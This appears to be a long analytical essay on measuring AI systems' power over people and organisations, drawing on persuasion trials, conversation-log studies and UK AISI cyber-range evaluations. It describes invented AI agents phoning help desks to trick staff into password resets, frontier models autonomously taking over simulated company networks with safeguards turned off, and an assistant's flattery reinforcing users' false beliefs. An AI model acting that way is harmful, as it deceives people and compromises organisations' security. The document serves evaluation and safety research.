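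A profile would have to record the means of exercising power, because they determine what would reduce it. Lazar describes three: affecting people's interests directly, changing their options, and changing their beliefs and desires. For example, a lending system might keep a customer from getting a cheap loan by refusing the application, leaving the loan off the list of options, or persuading the customer that an expensive one is better. M could be 0.4 in all three cases, but an appeal would help with the first, a complete list with the second, and independent advice with the third. The same field should record the system's access, because an evaluator can remove a permission and check whether M for that means falls to zero.

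### Baseline, amount and reliability

M can't be interpreted without a baseline, because changing the baseline can change M completely. When a navigation app sends a driver down a side street, M is near 1 if the driver would otherwise have stayed on the main road, and near 0 if the car's built-in navigation would have given the same advice.

Reliability is how often an attempt succeeds, together with how certain the evaluator is of that figure. Even an exact M doesn't determine reliability. An M of 0.3 could mean that the holder raises a probability from 0 to 0.3 and usually fails, or that it raises one from 0.7 to 1 and never fails.

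A holder that can try again may be much more reliable than its results on single attempts suggest. Take an AI agent that telephones a company's help desk and tries to talk the staff into resetting somebody else's password. In this invented case, each call works with probability 0.3, and nobody resets the password without a call. If the calls are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

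1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832

The entry could be 0.3 if the agent can make one call, or 0.83 if it can make five. If the help desk locks the account after the first failed call, the figure stays at 0.3 however many calls the agent can make. If each failure has an even chance of triggering the lock, five calls succeed with probability 0.46, and even unlimited calls would barely raise that.

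The gain from repeated attempts also disappears if a target that refuses once will always refuse. If three in ten help desks will reset the password for any caller and the other seven never will, a first call to a random desk works with probability 0.3, but calling the same desk again adds nothing. If instead half the desks reset it with probability 0.6 on each call and half never do, at least one of five calls to the same desk succeeds with probability 0.49. An agent that calls five different desks has a 0.83 chance of getting at least one password, even if each desk always gives the same answer. The entry should therefore state whether the repeated attempts are on one target or spread over many.

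The baseline has to cover the same period as the attempts. For example, a customer might have a 0.1 chance of cancelling a subscription on any given day, and a 0.3 chance on days when an assistant recommends it. Over five independent days, the probability of cancelling is 0.83 with daily recommendations and 0.41 without them, so M is 0.42. An evaluator who subtracted the one-day baseline would report 0.73.

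### Costs to both sides

In 1957, Dahl measured power by its effects on the target. In *Measurement of Social Power, Opportunity Costs, and the Theory of Two-Person Bargaining Games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that an adequate measure also needs both parties' opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by choosing one course over another. He defined the *costs* of A's power over B as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its *strength* as what B would lose by not complying, since that loss measures B's incentive to comply.

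An example of Baldwin's shows why recording both costs is useful. A man who wants a loaf of bread can point a gun at the shopkeeper, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the tag. The gun, the million and the tag price would all probably work, so M is close to 1 for each. The million costs the buyer far more than the tag price. The shopkeeper might be killed if he refuses the gunman, but he loses only the profit on one loaf if he refuses an ordinary customer. Without the two costs, the entries for robbery and shopping would be nearly the same.

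Baldwin adds that people are rarely just willing or unwilling. Few college professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse to do it for a million. The probability p1 therefore depends on what the holder can offer or threaten, so the profile needs separate entries for an agent with a budget of a hundred dollars and one with a hundred thousand.

An AI system doesn't pay its own bills, so the cost to the holder means the cost to whoever runs it. Cost per success can be very different from cost per attempt. If each call to a help desk costs $6 and independently has a 0.3 chance of success, a success costs 6/0.3 = $20 on average. If instead three desks in ten always grant the agent's request and the rest never do, and the agent stops at its first success or after five calls, it makes an average of 3.8 calls per desk. Those calls cost $22.80, and the agent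 succeeds at 30% of desks, so each success costs 22.80/0.3 = $76. Detection adds another cost. If the agent gets one call per desk and each failure also exposes a false identity worth $30, a success costs (6 + 0.7 × 30)/0.3 = $90.

Automation can change the target's costs too. Lazar describes car leases in which software disables the vehicle as soon as the driver misses a payment, whereas lenders once relied on uncertain debt collection. A more certain penalty affects the driver's decision more, just as a larger one would. If losing the car would cost the driver $1,000 and collectors used to succeed one time in five, the expected cost of not paying rises from $200 to $1,000. The lender's power, in Harsanyi's sense, becomes five times as strong even if the lease names the same penalty.

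The cost of refusing can also be imaginary. A chatbot might wrongly tell a tenant that he will lose his home if he disputes a rent increase. He pays, although disputing it would have cost him nothing. Baldwin says that an influence attempt is meant to change the cost the target *perceives*, so an evaluator should record the real and perceived costs separately where they differ. A large gap between them suggests that accurate information would remove much of the system's power.

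The holder's costs are harder to interpret. In *Some Questions about the Concept of Power*, Nagel (1968) saw pitfalls in Harsanyi's formulation of them and emphasized the weaker party's influence on the stronger. As Baldwin reports the argument, A has to threaten, reward or monitor B because B is reluctant, so A's spending is partly a sign of B's power over A. Nagel later qualified this because such effects do not always follow from what the weaker party wants. The qualification matters for AI systems because an attack on a bank may become cheaper when the bank relaxes its security or when computing becomes cheaper, and only the first is a change in the bank's resistance. The entry should give the main reason for the cost as well as the amount.

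Baldwin's handbook chapter mentions two further costs. One is the cost to the target of complying, since some writers attribute more power to a party that can get others to do costly things. The other is the harm a holder can do even when the target doesn't comply. For example, an agent that fails to extort money from a hospital may still shut down the hospital's booking system for a day. An entry that records only whether the hospital paid would show an M of zero, so the shutdown needs its own row.

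### What the target keeps

Two systems can have the same M over a target and still leave it in different positions. A company can release a wrongly withheld payment later, but nobody can make a published trade secret confidential again. The profile should therefore record whether the target can refuse the effect before it happens, whether it can reverse the effect afterwards, and how long refusing or reversing takes.

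Sometimes A influences B without making a request that B could refuse. In another of Baldwin's examples, A secretly turns up the heating in B's room and B takes off a sweater. B was free to keep it on but never knew that anyone was trying to influence him. A system that rearranges search results or hides a menu option works in much the same way, so the right to refuse means little unless the target also knows what the system did.

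Whether people lose power when an AI system gains it is a separate question. Bales argues that they don't have to. He says the opposing argument, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, confuses power over someone with power *to* do things, and holds only for power over someone. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, while patients, now healthier, can also do more. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This argument concerns power to do things, so it does not by itself show that humans will lose power.

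Humans might lose power because of how an AI system gains its abilities or how it uses them. Bales notes that a new mining technology can increase the supply of a resource for everybody, while theft gives one party more by leaving another with less. Even an honest purchase can leave less for others if the stock is limited. Evaluators therefore need to measure the abilities of the people affected as well as the system's.

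For example, suppose a clinic can find an interpreter for 60 per cent of the patients who need one, and then installs a translation system that raises the share served to 95 per cent. On the first day, the system's M over whether a patient gets interpreting is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, because the clinic would return to its old arrangements if the system failed. Two years later, most of the interpreters have found other work and the clinic could serve only 30 per cent without the system, so M has risen to 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The clinic serves more patients than it did before the installation, but would now serve fewer if the system failed. To see both changes, an evaluator would have to record the share of patients the clinic could serve with and without the system at both dates.

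Power over someone does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He reserves *domination* for illegitimate power over others and stays mostly neutral on what makes it illegitimate. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund ask in *Power and Luck* (2005) whether people who disagree about legitimacy could still agree on an analysis of who has power. A profile depends on at least partial agreement of this kind. It can include facts that both sides would want, such as whether the target consented and whether it can appeal, and let each side judge legitimacy for itself.

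### Time, conditions and propensity

An entry needs the date of the test because it can become outdated. The AI model or its permissions may change, and in Oberman's model, people follow an adviser more often as they stop checking. The entry also needs the length of time over which the evaluator looked for an effect, since a chatbot might change a person's answer to a question asked immediately after the conversation but not their answer to the same question a month later.

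The conditions are anything in place during the test that could change the result, such as safeguards, human supervision, how busy the target was, and whether people knew they were dealing with an AI system. An agent that can get a false invoice past one tired clerk may fail when two people check every invoice. An entry that omits these conditions would suggest that the agent has a general power over the company.

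Propensity needs its own column because M describes what happens *if* the system acts. Bales similarly distinguishes the mere ability to control people, which is already domination on some accounts, from the active use of that ability. Suppose one system has an M of 0.97 and a 0.01 chance of performing the act in a given month, while another has an M of 0.01 and a 0.97 chance. Multiplying gives 0.0097 for both, even though changing one instruction could make the first system dangerous within days, while the second can do little harm however often it acts.

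The column should also record who prompts the act. A model that almost never tries to deceive a customer on its own may do so every time its operator tells it to. An average of the two rates would be misleading for both situations.

### One complete entry

The following invented entry concerns an assistant that recommends suppliers to hospital purchasing managers. The evaluators gave 200 managers a file containing the assistant's recommendation of supplier X, and gave another 200 the same file without the recommendation.

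| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | One copy of a language model that can read price lists but cannot place orders; the hospital runs it and can change its instructions |
| Target | A purchasing manager at a medium-sized hospital |
| Issue | Choosing supplier X for next year's surgical gloves |
| Means and access | A one-page recommendation of X in the manager's inbox |
| Baseline | The same file with no recommendation |
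| Amount (M) | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Reliability | 140 of 200 managers chose X with the recommendation and 50 of 200 without it; 95 per cent interval for M from 0.36 to 0.54; one attempt per manager |
| Costs | $2 per recommendation for the hospital; half an hour for a manager who refuses, to write a justification |
| Refusal and reversal | The manager can choose another supplier, or cancel free of charge within 14 days of signing |
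| Time and conditions | One decision in March; all prices within 5 per cent of one another; managers know that an AI system wrote the recommendation |
| Propensity | Without any instruction to favour X, the assistant recommends it over a better offer in 4 of 200 files |

The amount changes considerably when somebody else does the assistant's job. Suppose the evaluators also test an experienced human buyer and an older model.

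| Baseline | Probability of choosing X | M of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a recommendation | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The older model recommends X | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The human buyer recommends X | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| The human buyer recommends whichever supplier she thinks best | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The last two rows use the same person as the substitute, but she acts differently in each. If she recommends X to everyone, she persuades almost as many managers as the assistant does. With 200 managers in each group, the interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the assistant may be no more persuasive than she is. But left to her own judgment, she would recommend X in only 40 per cent of files. Managers choose X with probability 0.65 when she recommends it and 0.05 when she recommends another supplier, so the overall probability that they choose X is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.29.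 An evaluator who writes "human expert" in the baseline field therefore also has to specify what the expert does.

Each baseline suits a different decision. A hospital choosing between the assistant and the buyer should use the buyer's judgment as the baseline. A developer that wants to know how much a new version adds should use the older model. An evaluator who wants to know how much managers depend on the recommendation needs the baseline with no recommendation.

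The human baseline can make a system look less important than it is. If the buyer needs half a day to write a recommendation, at a cost of $200, reaching a thousand hospitals would cost $200,000 with her and $2,000 with the assistant, but M would still be 0.05. Using an older model as the baseline causes a different problem, because the baseline changes with every release. Five successive versions could each add 0.05 to the probability that managers choose X, and no single comparison would look alarming, although together they add 0.25. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping at least one baseline fixed from year to year.

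### Which entries to include

Each row requires a lot of information, and the list of targets and issues has no natural end because a general-purpose chatbot could affect almost anybody on almost anything. Baldwin's advice to fit each case to the purpose is right, but the evaluator still has to decide where to stop.

One workable rule is for the evaluator to first list everyone who reads the system's output, is subject to its actions or depends on its service. For each of them, she keeps the issues on which a plausible value of M would change the decision the profile is for, such as whether to let the system place orders. Two issues can share a row if the same answer would do for both. Surgical gloves and paper masks could probably share one, but heart valves would need their own. She should publish the issues she considered and dropped, so that others can challenge the choice. The rule will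 still miss targets that nobody knew the system could reach, and an incident involving one of them is a reason to add a row.

Some rows will stay empty because testing is expensive or nobody has found a safe way to do it. The evaluator should mark these "unknown", never zero. If untested entries counted as zero, a developer could make a system look less powerful by testing it less. A zero is justified without a test only if the holder clearly has no connection to the target, as with a model on a sealed computer. An estimate borrowed from a similar system is better than nothing, but the entry should name that system.

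If an entry records a success rate of zero from testing, it should also give the number of attempts, because the true rate could be higher. An agent that fails in all of 20 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is about 1 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success per independent attempt, and nobody to stop it, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

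## How can an AI system's power over individual users be measured?

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure an AI system's power over individual people. Researchers randomly assign people to either a conversation in which the system tries to persuade them or a neutral one, which serves as the control. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the control group shows what the other group would have done without the attempt. If the response is yes or no, such as whether someone signs a petition, Dahl's M is the difference between the two groups' yes rates.

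Many trials measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 instead. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 52 to 62, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. Only the second case changes how many people are on the "agree" side. The average shift still converts exactly to an average M. For any cut-off on the scale, the conversation changes the probability that a person ends up above it, and that change is an M. Averaged over all cut-offs, M equals the average shift divided by 100, so a 10-point shift means an average M of 0.10.

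### Persuasion trials

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 online participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

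The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, shifting agreement by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
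| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

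The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. At the slower pace, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This finding belongs in the part of a profile that covers the AI's means. A platform that capped the length and speed of messages might remove the AI's advantage over a skilled human without changing the model, although the AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached debater.

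In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children each tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The charity had still received the original gifts,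 so an entry about a single payment can matter even if the change of mind does not last.

Larger trials a year earlier varied the AI system itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The average version shifted opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

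Two releases of the same model can differ considerably in persuasiveness. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies. This increased the opinion shift from a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, far less than many people worried about tailored propaganda would expect.

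### How the effect varies with the issue and the person

Changes in what people think and changes in what they do need separate rows. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they submitted a form with their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the probability of signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, so M was 0.128 and 0.197.

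The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies had a similar result. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures came mainly from people who already had.

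Results also varied by issue and person in the comparison with human experts. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten proposals. It was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly hostile to the proposal and 3.7 among those who were fairly friendly, perhaps partly because the friendly group had less room to increase their support. Of the initial opponents who talked to an AI, 48 per cent became supporters, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

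Most of this evidence comes from British adults on one recruitment website. In the United States, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that written AI messages could shift attitudes even on an assault weapons ban. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In the British trials of 2025, by contrast, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The studies used different models, issues and designs, so nobody can yet attribute the different results to the country.

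Trust in the system is another condition to record. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI system persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. A measurement taken among people who trust a chatbot may no longer hold after a scandal about its political bias.

### One trial as a profile entry

The donation experiment makes a good entry because it tested one model on one charity, with real money.

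| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Claude Opus 4.6 in a text chat, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves |
| Target | An adult who joined a paid online study |
| Issue | Giving any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children |
| Means and access | One conversation, typically ten minutes long |
| Baseline | A conversation with a professional canvasser |
| Amount (M) | 0.06 |
| Reliability | 95 per cent interval for M from 0.026 to 0.095; 1,528 people talked to the AI and 1,019 to a canvasser |
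| Costs | Refusing costs the participant nothing; the canvassers earned £140 an hour; the AI's running cost is unknown |
| Refusal and reversal | The participant can keep the whole bonus, or end the chat after two exchanges |
| Time and conditions | Decision straight after the chat; participants did not know whether their partner was an AI |
| Propensity | Unknown, because the researchers told the model to seek donations |

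M was only 0.06 for giving anything at all, but the average gift differed by 14.7 pence in the pound. By the cut-off rule from the start of this section, that difference means M averaged 0.147 over every amount from nothing to £1, so it must have been above 0.147 for some larger amounts. The AI's main advantage over the canvassers was in getting donors to give more, and an evaluator who recorded only whether people gave would miss most of that advantage.

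### Do paid participants overstate the effect?

The participants in these trials had agreed to talk to someone in return for payment. In ordinary life, many people would ignore a chatbot that brought up nuclear disarmament. All three British papers acknowledge this. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The objection holds for invitations. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to chat with an AI about a petition and 2 per cent accept. If those who accept respond as the participants in the second petition experiment did, the M of sending an invitation is 0.02 × 0.197, or about 0.004. That would still produce about 3,900 extra signatures. A profile should list the M of an invitation and the M of a conversation in separate rows, because a campaign controls whom it invites but not who replies.

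This objection is weaker against the comparison with human experts, because they had the same paid audience. Participants in the 2025 trials could also have left after two exchanges and still received their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

Paid trials could also understate an AI system's power. A participant has one or a few conversations with an unfamiliar system, while someone who uses an assistant every day may have hundreds with one they have come to trust. Whether the effects of these conversations build up is an open question that single-conversation trials cannot answer.

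### Is it power if the reasons are good?

If an AI system gives people sound evidence and they change their minds after weighing it, it seems odd to say that the system has power over them, just as a driver who takes another road after hearing that a bridge is closed has not submitted to anybody. On this view, much of what the trials measured counts as teaching rather than power.

Lazar disagrees. He imagines a woman who wants a rival firm's secrets and shows an employee evidence that revealing them would benefit society. She changes the employee's beliefs and desires to get what she wants, and Lazar counts this as an exercise of power. It is also power under Dahl's definition, since the employee does something he would not otherwise have done.

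The trials give some support to both sides. Models persuaded mainly by supplying information, and 81 per cent of their claims in the 2025 trials were accurate. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. But participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied. In the most persuasive combinations in 2025, about 30 per cent of claims were false, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The researchers also chose which side each model argued, from a balanced set of liberal and conservative positions. If an operator can move an audience towards whichever position it picks, the audience is not responding only to the balance of the evidence.

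The objection therefore matters more for deciding whether the power is bad than for measuring it. An evaluator can record how many of the system's claims were accurate without changing M. She could also tell participants afterwards which claims were false and measure their opinions again. Any effect that disappeared would have depended on the falsehoods.

### Influence that no single attempt reveals

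In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that one party can have power over another by shaping what the other wants, so that the two never come into conflict. Political scientists often call this the third face of power; the first two are winning open disputes and keeping matters off the agenda. This third face is a problem for the trials above, which treat people's wants as given and test one attempt to change a response.

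For example, a shopping assistant might recommend the same brand of coffee for a year. If researchers then withhold the recommendation from half of its users for one evening, that half might buy the brand almost as often as the other half, so the M of one more recommendation might be 0.02. But if 60 per cent of users now choose the brand unprompted, compared with 35 per cent of similar people who never had the assistant, the M of the whole year is 0.25. To measure that, the researchers would have to assign access to the assistant at random at the start of the year and compare the two groups at the end.

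Measuring dependence requires a different test, taking the assistant away. If reliance grows with use, as in Oberman's model, long-term users may do worse without the assistant than people who never had it. An evaluator could pause the assistant for a random half of its long-term users and count how many still finish their tasks. Comparing the paused users with those who kept the assistant measures its current power over whether the tasks get done. A further comparison with people who never had it shows whether the paused users have become less able to do the tasks themselves or have only lost a convenience.

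Long trials of this kind are expensive, and people in the control group could easily start using another chatbot. Records of real conversations are much easier to obtain.

### What real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were themselves at Anthropic. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgments are not authentically their own, or actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone deeply values, they mainly counted conversations with the *potential* for one of three harms:

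| Potential harm | Definition | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the assistant | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over actions or decisions that involve their values | The user outsources many decisions in different parts of life |

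One Claude model screened the conversations and another rated how severe each case was. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software, a difference in risk that an average over all users would hide.

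The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and such signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no signs of distorted value judgments, but warn that people may not notice such a change or may never return to the chat to mention it.

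Flattery was the most common route to a distorted belief. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. Such agreement may only look like influence, as with Dahl's chameleon, or it may turn a passing suspicion into a conviction. The counts cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they include no baseline for what users would have believed without Claude's agreement. A trial could distinguish between them by randomly varying how readily the assistant agrees.

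Some conversations also showed dependence, with users asking whether to shower or eat first, or saying that they could not make decisions alone. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference or lost skill as disempowering in itself. On their account, a driver who can no longer navigate without GPS has lost a skill but may be no worse off. A profile would still record the GPS system's power over whether the driver arrives, because an outage could leave the driver stranded.

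Users approved more often than average of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. They also approved of conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs, though less often of those in which they regretted their actions. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of power.

The rates are rough. They come from one company's product, and each conversation was studied separately, so they cannot show how a person changes over months. The rating model's scores were within one level of human raters' scores more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The trials measured what AI systems can do when told to persuade, whereas these rates reflect what an assistant does in everyday use, which is closer to propensity.

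### What usage logs can add

Another use of records is to ask how often people get what they came for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing this with how often they would get it by chance. Let P be the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and Q the probability that a session satisfies a goal picked at random from a list of candidates. Then

floor = P log2(P/Q) + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

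The result is a lower bound, in bits, on how much a session reveals about the user's goal (goal revelation). If outcomes are unrelated to what users want, P equals Q and the bound is zero.

Suppose an airline's customer-service assistant ends every session with a refund, a new flight, a voucher or a call from staff. Each customer wants one of these, and equal numbers want each, so Q is 0.25.

| Share of customers who get what they want (P) | Floor (bits) |
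|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.42 |

A fall from 0.96 to 0.21 over a year would be a reason to investigate. But an evaluator must check whether P is above or below Q as well as looking at the floor. In the last row, an assistant that never gives customers what they want scores higher than one that satisfies half of them, because its refusals still reveal something about their goals.

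The floor doesn't show who is responsible either, since customers may get fewer refunds because the airline changed its policy rather than because of the assistant. If the airline randomly assigns customers to two versions of the assistant, and 80 per cent attain their goals with one and 50 per cent with the other, the choice of version has an M of 0.30 over whether they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against rewarding a system for a high floor, since that would corrupt the measurement.

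Logs are least useful for measuring the third face of power. If the assistant persuades every customer to want a voucher and then gives every customer one, P is 1, Q is still 0.25, and the formula returns the maximum of 2 bits. The true figure is zero, because an observer who already knows that everybody wants a voucher learns nothing from watching. The formula gives too high a figure because it assumes that all four goals are equally common. An evaluator could catch this case by comparing what customers ask for when they arrive with what they say they want later in the chat. But if their wants had changed before they opened the chat, the log would not show it.

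## How can its power over organisations and governments be measured?

Randomised trials work well for individual users, because researchers can recruit thousands of them, but are much harder to run on organisations. Britain has only one Department for Work and Pensions, and few companies would volunteer for a test of whether an AI system could shut them down. Evaluators can instead let a system attack a simulated company, work out which of a real company's tasks depend on the system, or study incidents after they happen.

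### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It was the first model to do so. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

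A profile would describe the target of these attacks as a small company with weak defences, and the issue as whether an attacker takes over its network. Nobody else attacks the simulated company, so p2 is 0 and M equals the success rate, which is 0.3 for the April version of Mythos Preview.

A success rate measured over ten attempts can differ a lot from the true rate by chance, and an exact 95 per cent interval shows how much. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the true success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that often. The table also includes two other AISI ranges, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

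| Range | Model | Successes | Exact 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72 to 100 per cent |
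| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 per cent |

The two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their scores on The Last Ones suggest. If they were equally capable, their nine successes in twenty attempts would still split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37 per cent of the time. AISI treats the newer version as a real improvement. The scores on The Last Ones are not enough to establish that, but AISI is probably right, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

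AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. The April version averaged 22, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. The averages and milestones are useful for tracking progress, but less useful for calculating M. Three of the April attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, and none of those seven took over the network. An attacker who gets that far may already have done some damage, but that is a different issue and needs its own row.

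Tests of individual skills are even further from measuring power. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level exercises, each of which tests one specific skill. In Dahl's terms, these skills are part of the base of a model's power. A model can have most of them and still usually fail to combine them into a successful attack.

The April version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a test that imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. At that point, the right entry for its power over the equipment was "unknown" rather than zero, which would have been out of date within weeks.

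Each entry also depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt on The Last Ones, and results were still improving at that limit. An M of 0.3 therefore applies only to attempts with that limit.

### How much the missing defenders matter

On these early ranges, the attacker started with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

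Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models solved it, according to results AISI published in December 2026. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

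Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations today, did not rely on cloud services. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

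The error changes the "means and access" field of the entry. The 12 successes in 12 attempts apply to an attacker who can already reach the company's internal systems, though without a password. Power over the same company from outside remains unknown. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range, which would split this entry into two.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results a floor rather than a ceiling. This is reasonable for the models' capability, since more computing, better supporting software or a human helper could improve their performance. But M over a real company could be lower than the results suggest, because the company may have people who respond to an attack.

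The speed of an attack becomes important once such people are present. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an attack in any given hour and stops every attack it notices. The probability that it misses an attack of each median length is

15.4 hours: 0.9^15.4 = 0.20

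42.6 hours: 0.9^42.6 = 0.01

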